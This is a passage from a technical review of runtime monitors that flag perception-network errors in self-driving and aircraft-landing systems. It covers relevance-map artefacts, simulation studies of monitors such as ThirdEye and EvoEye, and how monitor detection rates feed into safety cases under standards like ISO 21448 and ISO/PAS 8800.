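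*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists LRP among the methods that give importance to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same problem with various methods in simulations, but says its extent in practice is hard to estimate. The paper describes a doctor who loses trust in a sound model because the model gives weight to a variable unrelated to the disease.

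### Artefacts and unstable maps

Some patterns in a relevance map come from the design of the network or from chance in its training. In *Fact or Artifact?*, Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues (2023) made synthetic images of two squares in random noise. The value of the left square determined the class and the right square was always the same, so they knew the right explanation for each image. They trained several networks, all of which classified every image correctly, and computed relevance with a rule that counts only contributions supporting the answer.

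| Network | Share of all relevance on the two squares | Left square's part of that share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no regularisation | 7% | 48% |
| Fully connected, regularised | 92% | 100% |
| Convolutional, regularised | 40% | 98% |
| Echo state network | 7% | 50% |

In the first network, the useless square received slightly more relevance than the one that determined the class, and most of the relevance fell on noise. The network's accuracy did not reveal this. The convolutional network's maps also contained square patches, because it applies the same weights at many positions. The echo state network, which keeps most of its weights random, processes an image strip by strip. Its maps had horizontal stripes when it processed columns and vertical stripes when it processed rows.

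Landt-Hayen and colleagues then used sea surface temperatures to recognise the climate pattern El Niño. When they fed the map into the echo state network by columns, relevance was highest between South Africa and Antarctica. A climate scientist could easily have mistaken this hot spot for a discovery, but a similar one had appeared on the synthetic images, in a narrow gap between invalid areas, and disappeared when they fed in the data differently. An unregularised network also produced two different relevance patterns from the same settings, depending on its random starting weights.

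Ordinary noise in the input can also shift a relevance map. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) computes the map for several noisy copies of an image and counts how often each pixel's score exceeds a threshold. If a pixel's true median score is below the threshold, the chance that its score exceeds the threshold in all five of five copies is at most 1/2⁵, or about 3%. In an image of 10,000 pixels, about 300 could still pass by chance. People can also alter explanations deliberately, and researchers later defeated an attribution-based detector of manipulated inputs.

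Bykov, Müller and colleagues (*How Much Can I Trust You?*, 2020) vary the network instead of the image. They run LRP 100 times with Monte Carlo dropout and take a percentile of each pixel's relevance across the resulting maps. If the 5th percentile is positive, the pixel's relevance is positive in about 95% of the maps. In a photograph that a network labelled "castle", ordinary LRP also gave relevance to a lamppost, but at the 5th percentile only the castle remained. On 300 ImageNet photographs, the 5th percentile identified the most important pixels better than ordinary LRP did.

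A monitor could treat the spread of these maps as a warning, but Bykov and colleagues used pixel flipping, which can't show whether the spread is larger for wrong outputs. Computing the spread for the van's camera would also take 1,000 backward passes a second.

### Recent repairs

In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) try to remove the basic rule's instability by dividing by the number of inputs instead of by the total contribution. In the earlier example with contributions of 10 and −9.9, the new rule gives relevances of 5 and −4.95 instead of 100 and −99. These add up to 0.05, so a neuron whose output is close to zero passes on little relevance. The rule has no settings to tune, but networks with skip connections still need to divide by the total contribution at those connections, which risks instability.

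*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that maps from modified backward rules represent the input information the network used in its decision, rather than scores of how important each input was. If so, such a map could help an engineer see what information reached the decision, but a threshold on the amount of relevance would have little meaning.

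Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on choices that papers often leave unstated, including what counts as a missing feature, what the method compares the input with and which quantity it conserves. They cite earlier work in which six methods' explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. They therefore propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices. Such reporting seems a minimum requirement for a monitor, because a software update that changed how the method treats constants could shift every relevance score without changing the network's outputs.

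### Reading a heatmap and running a monitor

A relevance map that no longer depends on the class misleads a person because it still traces a recognisable object. A monitor doesn't depend on how the map looks, but its records for "pedestrian" and "cyclist" would become nearly identical, and it would mostly measure activity in the lower layers. Engineers can check for this before launch by computing the relevance of a second class on the same images. Choosing the rule whose maps change most under randomisation would be a mistake, because that could select for noise. A person can overlook some speckle in a heatmap, but a monitor needs wider limits to avoid false alarms from the noise, so it misses more errors.

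Fixed artefacts have the opposite effect. A person may mistake a stripe or patch for evidence, but a monitor does not flag it because it also appears in the training record. Retraining could move the stripe, so the engineers would then have to rebuild the record. A suppressor can lead a person to distrust a correct answer on any day with glare, whereas the monitor raises a false alarm only when the glare is stronger than any in its training record.

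Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a more serious problem for a person reading a heatmap than for a monitor. It undermines inferences such as an engineer's conclusion from a heatmap that the network would still recognise a pedestrian without a reflective vest. A monitor needs only a statistical link between relevance and errors in one particular network, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

Testing whether relevance scores are linked to wrong answers requires labelled errors. Engineers could run the same monitor with the real relevance scores, with scores computed after randomising the top layers, and with activations alone. If all three had the same detection rate at the same false alarm rate, the relevance scores would add no useful information about the decision. Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance with activations, but they did so to detect unfamiliar species rather than wrong answers.

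## Experiments in simulated driving and landing

Researchers tested nearly all the checks described so far on collections of separate images. In a moving vehicle, the network's outputs affect what the camera records next, and a warning helps only if it comes early enough. Researchers usually study this feedback and the timing of warnings in simulators, where a network can crash a car hundreds of times without hurting anyone.

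### The same network on recordings and in a closed loop

An offline test runs a network on recorded images. For a network that steers, each image comes with a correct angle θᵢ, usually the one a human driver chose, and the test compares it with the network's angle θ̂ᵢ:

mean absolute error = (|θ₁ − θ̂₁| + … + |θₙ − θ̂ₙ|) / n.

In a closed-loop test, the steering angle the network outputs turns a simulated car, and the simulator draws the next image from the car's new position. Engineers then measure what the car does.

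Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested steering networks from a public competition both offline and in a closed loop. In the closed-loop test, straying 1.5 metres or more from the centre of the lane counted as a safety violation. Large offline errors always led to severe violations in the closed loop, but many violations also occurred there in scenarios where the offline errors were small.

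A small error can have this effect if it keeps the same direction. Suppose that the van drives at 10 metres per second on a straight road, with 2.7 metres between its axles, and that its network always turns the front wheels half a degree too far to the left. After s metres, the van is off course by about

½ × (tan 0.5° / 2.7) × s² metres.

This reaches 1.5 metres after about 30 metres, or three seconds. A second network is wrong by a full degree, but its error alternates between left and right ten times a second. These errors mostly cancel, so the van is only about 10 centimetres off course after three seconds. Because the second network's mean absolute error is twice as large, the offline test would favour the first network, which leaves the lane.

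A well-trained network might detect the drift and steer back. Recordings are a poor test of this because the human driver mostly stayed near the centre of the lane. Once the van has drifted, its camera images are taken from positions that are rare in the recordings, and the network may make larger mistakes there.

In a larger study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce simulation time by looking for conditions under which offline results reliably matched closed-loop ones. They ran three networks through more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours, and found no condition in which the two agreed with a probability above 71%. An offline test can therefore reject a bad steering network without closed-loop simulation, but it can't show that a network is safe to use in a vehicle. All three networks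 turned images directly into steering commands. In a system with separate planning software, the planner could reduce the effects of some perception errors and increase the effects of others.

### Warning before the car leaves the road

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with two monitors built for driving, SelfOracle and ThirdEye.

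SelfOracle, from 2020, uses an autoencoder trained on images of normal driving. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs an approximation of the image from them. In operation, SelfOracle calculates the mean squared pixel difference between the camera image and its reconstruction. A large difference suggests that the image is unlike the training data. SelfOracle does not examine the driving network's internal computation, so if the network is faulty on a sunny road, the camera images show little sign of the fault until the car starts to drift.

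ThirdEye, from 2022, computes an attention map for each image, which shows the areas that influenced the driving network, and reduces this heatmap to a single suspicion score. The score can be the average of the heatmap's values or an autoencoder's error in reconstructing the heatmap. Grewal and colleagues used the version that had worked best, which relies on the heatmap's derivative. Of the monitors tested in simulated driving, ThirdEye is the closest to a check based on layer-wise relevance.

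DAVE-2, a small neural network designed by NVIDIA, steered the test car at 30 miles per hour in a simulator from the education company Udacity. The car left the track 265 times across three groups of simulations. The first group had severe weather or darkness, the second had milder rain, fog and snow, and the third had sunshine but used deliberately faulty networks. A monitor caught a failure if it raised an alarm within a set window before the car left the track. Earlier studies in this simulator had found that three seconds of warning is enough to prevent a failure at 30 miles per hour.

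Grewal and colleagues set each threshold using sunny driving. They took the highest score in each window, fitted a gamma distribution to these values, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of sunny windows should exceed it. That share was 0.1% for the ensembles, 1% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 5% for ThirdEye. With one-second windows, these settings correspond to a false alarm about every 17 minutes, 100 seconds and 20 seconds, respectively. For each method, they picked the setting that performed best on the test failures, so all the results are somewhat optimistic.

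The table averages the three groups. The column of true alarms also averages the three warning times.

| Monitor | Caught at 1 s | Caught at 2 s | Caught at 3 s | Alarms that were true | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
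| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% | 105 times that of an ensemble |

Ensembles did best overall, whereas simple confidence scores were hard to beat on the photograph benchmarks. A steering network like DAVE-2 outputs an angle, so the simplest check, softmax confidence, was not available.

The abstract claims that ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms. That fits the ensemble of 50 in severe weather, but with five networks only 42% of alarms there were true, compared with 72% for SelfOracle. The study's main score hides this difference. With precision P and recall R, it is

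F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R),

which gives recall much more weight than precision. A monitor that catches every failure still scores about 0.88 when 58% of its alarms are false.

The results on faulty networks are the best argument for looking inside a network. SelfOracle caught only 57% of these networks' failures, while ThirdEye caught 95% and the ensemble of five caught 92%. The ensemble result is hard to interpret, though, because Grewal and colleagues scored recordings of earlier simulations and trained new networks for the ensembles, so the ensemble apparently did not include the faulty network that was driving. If so, it could react to the camera images as the car drifted, but not to the fault itself.

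Using recordings also meant that no alarm ever slowed a car, so the results don't show how many failures a warning would have prevented. The study counted false alarms only in sunny simulations, so a monitor would not have been penalized for raising an alarm throughout a foggy lap that the car was handling well.

Failures were also far more common than they would be on real roads. If a car left the road once in 1,000 hours, even the ensembles' intended false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 3,600 false alarms for every true alarm.

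### The cost of a heatmap for every image

Grewal and colleagues do not say which ensemble was 105 times as fast as ThirdEye. If it was the ensemble of five, ThirdEye took about 260 milliseconds per image, well over the 100 milliseconds that the van's camera allows. They measured these times on an ordinary processor, and a graphics card would probably be faster. ThirdEye's techniques run the driving network several times per image, whereas LRP needs only one backward pass, so a relevance monitor might need considerably less computation.

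Ensembles may not use so little memory in larger systems either. DAVE-2 has ten layers and takes up about 4.7 megabytes, so even 50 copies fit easily in memory, but five copies of a much larger network might not fit in the van's computer.

### Consistent answers to altered images

A check that needs less computation runs the driving network once more on an altered copy of the image. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, take this idea from metamorphic testing. Testers use that method when they don't know the correct output for an input, and check whether the outputs for two related inputs are consistent. If the network turns left on a certain image, it should turn right by the same amount on the mirror image. Their monitor can also darken the image slightly, raise its contrast, add noise or blur it, and none of these changes should affect the steering.

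For the mirror image, the score is

u = |−(steering for the original) − (steering for the mirror image)|.

Suppose that the van's network steers 5° to the left, written as −5, and 2° to the right on the mirror image. The expected answer for the mirror image was 5, so the score u is the difference, 3. The monitor adds up the last k scores, weighting the most recent by 1, the one before it by ½, the next by ⅓ and so on. With k = 3, a single score of 3 surrounded by zeros raises the total to 3 at most, but three such scores in a row raise it to 5.5. A lasting inconsistency can therefore cross the threshold when a brief jump of the same size does not.

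Ayerdi and colleagues tested the monitor on a small physical car and in simulation. On the physical car, it detected up to 65% of anomalies with an external cause, such as fog, and up to 100% of those caused by a faulty network. In simulation, the figures were up to 54% and 88%. They report that it matched or outperformed SelfOracle, ensembles and dropout. Grewal and colleagues, however, found a clear advantage for ensembles, so the ranking seems to depend on the car, the failures and how thresholds are set.

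Attribution-based confidence, described earlier, also classifies altered copies, but it may need a hundred of them and an attribution map to choose the changes. Both methods can miss a mistake that the network repeats on the copies. If the van's network overlooks a cyclist at dusk, it will probably overlook the cyclist in the mirror image too. False alarms are also possible, as Ayerdi and colleagues acknowledge, because the network may be right about the original and wrong only about the copy. They therefore keep the changes small enough that the network should handle them.

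### Predicting collisions from several modules

Many self-driving systems use separate modules to detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. The way these modules interact can cause a collision even if no single output looks unusual. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) therefore monitors the messages of all four modules in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

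At each moment, EvoEye takes the positions of detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the planned path and the control commands, and turns each into a short list of numbers. A small network combines the lists from the last five moments, which cover a quarter of a second, and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. This takes 2.49 milliseconds, while Apollo's control cycle lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds.

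Cheng and colleagues tested it in the CARLA simulator in two kinds of scenario. On a highway, six vehicles changed lanes or braked around the car, and at an intersection without protected turns, five other vehicles crossed its path or merged. They used validation data to set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of safe frames, where a frame is one moment of a run. They compared it with an autoencoder modelled on SelfOracle and two rule-based indicators, one of which was the time until a collision at current speeds. The row for collision-free runs is calculated from the published figures.

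| | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs with a collision | 25 of 75 | 99 of 132 |
| Unsafe frames flagged by EvoEye | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Unsafe frames flagged by the best other method | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| Flagged frames that were unsafe | 21.7% | 71.1% |
| Collision runs with at least one alarm | 25 of 25 | 98 of 99 |
| Collision-free runs with at least one alarm | 42 of 50 | 26 of 33 |
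| Median warning before the collision | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |

The gains of 37.8 and 29.8 percentage points in flagged unsafe frames are large. EvoEye's detection of nearly all collisions is much less impressive, because it also raised an alarm in most runs without a collision. Cheng and colleagues make the same objection to some of the other methods, whose scattered false alarms happened to fall in collision runs. This objection also makes the highway warning time less convincing. A frame counts as unsafe only in the last three seconds before a collision, so the frame results count a warning 4.2 seconds ahead as a false alarm. Some of these early alarms may have had nothing to do with the collision.

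A stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of safe frames, reduced false alarms at the intersection to 4 of the 33 collision-free runs, but EvoEye then missed 35 of the 99 collisions. On the highway, EvoEye still raised an alarm in 30 of 50 collision-free runs and missed four collisions.

Some of these alarms may have been reasonable warnings of a near miss. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) look for near misses in simulations that ended without a crash. Their program, Foresee, finds points where another road user comes close to the car or crosses its path, changes a detail such as the other vehicle's model or steering, and runs that part again. In one example, a slow vehicle crosses safely in front of the car, but replacing it with a faster model causes a collision. A test that counts only collisions would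 score the original run as safe and a monitor's warning to the driver as a false alarm.

Foresee is a tool for finding failures before launch, so its results don't measure how well a monitor works on the road, but they do suggest which signals are useful. Forecasts based on the movements of nearby vehicles helped find 38% more failures than SelfOracle's reconstruction error did, probably because a dangerous moment in traffic can look ordinary on camera.

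EvoEye can also improve by collecting more data. After training, it runs six more hours of simulation, mainly on scenarios similar to those where it performed badly, and then trains again. At the 5% setting, this raised the share of unsafe frames it flagged from 48.9% to 56.4% on the highway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the intersection. With six hours of randomly chosen scenarios instead, the share fell to 42.6% on the highway and rose only to 69.5% at the intersection.

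Monitoring all four modules instead of only the perception messages raised EvoEye's F1 score only modestly, from 28.3% to 30.1% on the highway and from 62.0% to 67.8% at the intersection. EvoEye also has a weakness that better training might not fix. It reads the positions of objects that Apollo has detected, so if the perception module misses a pedestrian, the prediction and planning modules will also treat the road as clear. EvoEye would then have to detect the danger from indirect signs, if there were any.

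### Safety gained and availability lost

A monitor that is always on alert prevents accidents by keeping the vehicle from doing its job. Dario and colleagues measure both sides of this in their study of runway detection during landing. For n images, they define

- safety gain = (wrong outputs that the monitor rejects) / n,
- residual hazard = (wrong outputs that it accepts) / n,
- availability cost = (correct outputs that it rejects) / n.

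Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. In the earlier example with 100 errors in 100,000 outputs, the van's check had a safety gain of 0.0006, a residual hazard of 0.0004 and an availability cost of about 0.02. Unlike the detection and false alarm rates, these measures depend on how often the network is wrong.

The landing study used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. The monitor for the operational design domain checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the normal range for a landing. A second monitor compared four simple properties of the image with the training data, and a third drew boxes around values inside the network, similar to the box monitor described earlier. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published measures.

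| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Boxes inside the network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| Flight position and image properties | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

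A monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would have a 20% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate. The flight-position and image-property monitors were hardly better than random rejection at finding errors on these images. Only the boxes clearly separated wrong outputs from correct ones.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But monitors that reject images at random would give a similar result. Two independent random monitors that each reject 20% of images would together catch 1 − 0.8² = 36% of errors, almost the same as the 37% for flight position and image properties. The flight-position monitor has another purpose, however. The system is not supposed to operate outside the normal range for a landing, even if the detector happens to be right, so engineers may not regard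 those rejections as a loss.

The boxes lost their advantage when the researchers added heavy random noise to the images. The detector failed on 82% of these images, and the boxes caught only about 6% of the errors while rejecting 46% of the correct outputs. This is probably because the box monitor examines the network's values for each runway the network has detected. If noise hides the runway completely, there is no detection to examine. The image-property monitor rejected every image at this noise level, which was sensible, but it also rejected nearly every image in lighter noise, when the detector was still right 68% of the time.

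These results are for single images. An aircraft takes many images during an approach, so a system could combine them or wait for a better view before abandoning the landing. Dario and colleagues consider the current availability too low for safety-critical use.

The measures are also useful for checking claims about a monitor. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built one from rules that people can read. They used recorded photographs from real roads instead of simulation, and described each by its weather, scene, time of day, brightness, sharpness and contrast. Their program groups similar conditions around a typical example p, and calculates how strongly new conditions o belong to a group of spread σ:

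membership = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²).

Conditions identical to the example get a value of 1, and conditions at a distance of σ get 0.5. The program found ten groups and identified two in which an object detector was unreliable. One of the two was dark city streets on clear nights. This helps an engineer decide where a car may drive.

The rules improved safety very little when used as a monitor. Their safety gain was 0.0175, compared with 0.19 for a decision tree and 0.20 for random alarms, although Salvi and colleagues claim in the abstract that the rules increased safety more than other monitors did. The rules had the lowest availability cost, at 0.014, because they seldom raised an alarm. Their safety gain was zero for the errors that the researchers considered hazardous, such as missing a stopped car ahead. A neural network that the researchers tried in place of the rules caught about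 85% of those errors, but its availability cost was 0.77.

Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the detector already being reliable in the conditions they selected, but it missed objects in about 41% of these images. The published figures are also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, since the images and the detector are the same, but the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47. Small differences between the monitors are therefore not reliable.

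### Letting the monitor act

None of these results shows what happens after an alarm. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a program that changes the car's behaviour. It considers the situations that could have produced the network's output and, if any of them threatens safety, makes the car react to the most dangerous one.

Suppose the van's engineers know that in rain, when a vehicle is x metres ahead, the network reports a distance between x and 1.5x. If it reports 30 metres, the true distance is between 20 and 30. If 20 metres would be dangerously close, the van brakes as if that were the distance, and otherwise the program changes nothing. In general, if M(x) is the set of outputs that the network may give in state x, the program needs all the states that fit an output y:

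M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}.

Miao and colleagues estimate this set from data with a Bayesian neural network, which returns a range of plausible values instead of a single one.

Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cruise control in different weather and found 45 scenarios in which the original system was unsafe. The correction made 33 of them safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average. The correction can fail when the true state lies outside the estimated set, and they suggest this is why the other 12 remained unsafe. The 2.8% applies to the corrected scenarios, so it doesn't measure how much the correction would slow a vehicle on the many trips where the original system would have been safe.

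This kind of fallback is less disruptive than stopping or calling a driver, so false alarms matter less. But it needs a detection to correct. If the network detects no vehicle, the engineers would have to include "a vehicle that the network missed" among the states consistent with that output, and the van might then brake on every empty road in the rain.

### What simulation cannot establish

A network or monitor may respond differently to rendered images than to real ones. Ul Haq and colleagues checked this for steering networks and found similar prediction errors on both. But their real recordings showed only sunny weather, while the simulator also offered rain and snow, so the comparison didn't test whether simulated snow is realistic enough. A monitor's scores may also differ between real and simulated images even when the network's average errors are similar. An autoencoder may rebuild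 a simulator's repetitive trees and road surfaces very well, which makes fog stand out. Real roads vary more even in good weather, so the threshold might have to be set too high to catch light fog.

Ayerdi and colleagues also tested their monitor on a small car, without rendered images, and it did better there than in simulation. But the two experiments used different cars and driving networks, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of rendering. In the landing study, Dario and colleagues didn't use the real footage in their test collection because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images, so its behaviour on a real approach remains untested.

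Deliberately created faults raise a similar doubt. Researchers make faulty networks by training them badly or mislabelling some of their data, and these networks may fail in ways that are easy to detect. The van's network would have passed its tests before launch, and its remaining mistakes could be rare and made with high confidence. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a change in how the software predicted other road users, and a monitor tested on badly trained steering networks might never detect that kind of fault.

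Cheng and colleagues trained and tested EvoEye on the same two kinds of scenario, varying the speeds and positions, so the results don't show how it would do at a roundabout. Even for highway scenarios of this kind, catching 25 collisions out of 25 is compatible with a true miss rate of about 11%, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. More simulation could lower that figure with little effort, but only for the kinds of collision the engineers had thought to simulate.

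## What a safety case would need from a per-output check

Even a monitor that catches 60% of the van's errors doesn't show whether the van is safe enough to drive. Engineers address that question in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to Hodge and colleagues, developers must get the safety case approved before launch and keep it valid for as long as the system operates.

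### Claims, evidence and doubts

Bloomfield and colleagues build their 2021 templates from claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim such as "the van is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one. Part of the van's case might look like this:

1. On its approved routes, the van hits pedestrians and cyclists less often than a stated rate.
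2. At most 4 in 10,000 of the outputs that reach the driving software are wrong.
3. The network errs on at most 1 in 1,000 outputs, and the monitor flags at least 60% of those errors.

Each step also needs a side claim that the narrower claims are enough to support the broader one. For example, if the engineers use a claim about wrong outputs to support a claim about collisions, they have to explain how often a wrong output leads to a collision.

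Bloomfield and colleagues also record doubts in the safety case, calling them defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a recording of an unflagged mistake that the engineers had claimed could not happen. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for a claim, such as the engineers having tested the monitor on the same images they used to set its threshold. Engineers can look for defeaters by building a counter-case to refute the claim. How much confidence remains afterwards is usually a matter of judgement, and Bloomfield and colleagues say that methods for calculating it are a research topic.

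### What standards and guidance ask for

A camera system with no broken parts can still miss a cyclist. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers malfunctions in road vehicles in ISO 26262, and hazards like this one in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Engineers who follow ISO 21448 set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. They can reduce the risk by restricting the function or handing over control, and they keep monitoring for problems after launch. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO moved a revision to the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Its scope includes hazards from remote assistance, such as when Waymo's assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus.

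ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, the uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements to suit every system, so it concentrates on how to build an argument for each project. It also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, so it applies to a learned monitor as well as to the network. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, and the 2024 edition remains in use. Work on two companion reports began in June, according to the German standards institute DIN's project pages, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

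*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of a network that detects stop signs. The developers have to analyse their datasets for gaps that could affect safety, trace each data requirement to a safety requirement, and report any part of the input space where the network falls short. People who did not develop the network create the final test images.

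In Hawkins's example, the data must represent every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. The levels he gives for these factors make 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for all 43 classes of sign would take about 74,000 images, but the example has roughly 52,000. Some combinations may not be viable, and the developers fill gaps with synthetic images. With synthetic images, it is again uncertain whether a network responds to artificial rain as it does to real rain.

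The chosen network meets its target up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. A monitor could support this part of the argument by detecting when fog on the road is thicker than that.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, reached its third edition in 2023. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of standards that set high-level objectives and expect a structured safety case, but don't prescribe exactly how developers must show they meet the objectives. Developers would then have to justify their choice of test data and monitors as part of the safety case.

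In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to define an operational design domain for the component that contains the network. Its guidance also distinguishes between monitoring inputs, outputs and internal representations. The published version of EASA's concept paper on machine learning is Issue 02, and EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as "proposed" in a paper prepared for a September conference. The concept paper is guidance, but binding rules may follow. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to individual areas of aviation.

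### The remaining error rate

Suppose that the network errs at rate p and the monitor catches a share d of the errors. The errors that get through make up

p(1 − d)

of all outputs. With p = 1 in 1,000 and d = 0.6, the remainder is 4 in 10,000. This holds only if d is the same in operation as in the test and the fallback always works in time. If the fallback works for a share r of the flagged errors, the remainder is p(1 − dr). With r = 0.9, that is 4.6 in 10,000.

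The value of r depends heavily on the choice of fallback. Suppose the van is travelling at 20 metres per second and the monitor raises an alarm 80 metres before an obstacle. Braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 50 metres, which leaves 30 metres, or 1.5 seconds, before the brakes must engage. An automatic braking system could react in that time. A driver who needs two seconds to take over would use up 40 metres, so the van would need 90 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle.

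Some errors also matter far more than others. Suppose that 60 of the network's 100 errors confuse vehicles with cyclists, and the other 40 report a clear road when a pedestrian is there. A monitor that flags all of the first 60 and none of the other 40 has a detection rate of 60%, but it catches none of the missed pedestrians. A safety case therefore needs p and d for hazardous errors specifically. Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements, such as a stated false alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

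### Validating the monitor

The engineers can measure d only on labelled errors, and the van's test set of 20,000 images contains just 20. If the monitor flags 12 of them, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. The estimate will also tend to be too high if the engineers used the same 20 errors to choose the threshold. They need one set of errors to choose the threshold and another to measure d, for the same reason the network needs separate validation and test sets.

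The engineers can at least count the wrong outputs that the monitor accepted, which avoids multiplying two uncertain numbers. Here there are 8 in 20,000, which is again 4 in 10,000. If operation resembles the test, they can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 7 in 10,000.

For a stricter target, the monitor doesn't reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the target is one wrong accepted output in a million. With p = 1 in 1,000, the monitor has to flag 99.9% of errors. By the 3/n bound, showing this takes 3,000 errors, all of them flagged, and the network makes 3,000 errors in about three million outputs. Testing the network and monitor together would also take three million outputs. In general, the engineers need 3/(1 − d) errors, and each takes 1/p outputs to find:

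3/(1 − d) × 1/p = 3/(p(1 − d)).

This is the 3/n bound for the combined system. The problem of held-out testing has returned one level up, at the same price.

Sampling suspicious images finds errors more efficiently, but it can distort the estimate of d. If the engineers look for errors among low-confidence outputs and then test a confidence monitor on those errors, the monitor will appear far better than it is unless they correct for how they chose the images.

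A change in conditions can affect both the network's error rate and the monitor's detection rate. On the route described earlier, where 10% of images show cyclists at dusk, the network's error rate rises to 5%. If the monitor catches only 30% of those errors, 3.5% of outputs are undetected errors, almost 90 times the figure in the safety case. Hodge and colleagues call for redundant techniques to monitor the monitors. A second monitor is useful if it catches errors the first one misses, but its detection rate also has to be measured on labelled errors, as would that of any further monitor.

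### Failures that network and monitor share

In the formula p(1 − d), d is the share of this network's own errors that the monitor catches, so the formula doesn't require the network and the monitor to fail independently. Independence matters when engineers take d from another source, such as a benchmark of unfamiliar images, or when they combine monitors. Two monitors that each catch 60% of errors will together catch 84% if their misses are independent, which leaves an error rate of 1.6 in 10,000. If they catch the same errors, together they still catch only 60%, which leaves 4 in 10,000.

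Hodge and colleagues call a detector a filter if it is part of the network and a wrapper if it is separate. A filter needs little extra computation, but its performance depends closely on the network's. A wrapper can provide a more independent check, but being a separate program doesn't by itself make it independent. For instance, a program that computes layer-wise relevance still shares the network's blind spots.

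A monitor with its own network avoids this problem, but it can still make mistakes similar to the main network's if the two were trained on similar images. Hodge and colleagues warn of a "feature gap", where objects with very different meanings share a texture or shape that misleads any algorithm relying on such features. If both networks use the same camera, glare can make both fail at once, much as Tesla's visibility monitor failed in the same conditions as the driving software.

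The monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues combines an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, and includes a side claim to justify the combination. For the van, good evidence for that side claim would be a list of labelled errors showing which guards flagged each one; separate detection rates for each guard would not be enough.

### When the fallback causes harm

Hawkins treats false detections of stop signs as a hazard, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind or provoke sudden overtaking. A monitor's false alarms can have the same effect. Let f be the false alarm rate, and let h be the average harm of an unnecessary fallback as a fraction of the harm of an unhandled error. The total risk is then proportional to

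p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)fh.

Without the monitor it would be p, so the monitor makes the van safer only if

h < pdr / ((1 − p)f).

With p = 1 in 1,000, d = 0.6, r = 0.9 and f = 2%, the limit on h is about 2.7%. If unnecessary braking does more than 2.7% as much harm as an unhandled error, the van is safer without the monitor. For a better network that errs once in 100,000 outputs, the limit falls to 0.027%. This is the base-rate problem again, measured in harm instead of false alarms, and it means that a monitor that helped an early version of the network could make a later version more dangerous.

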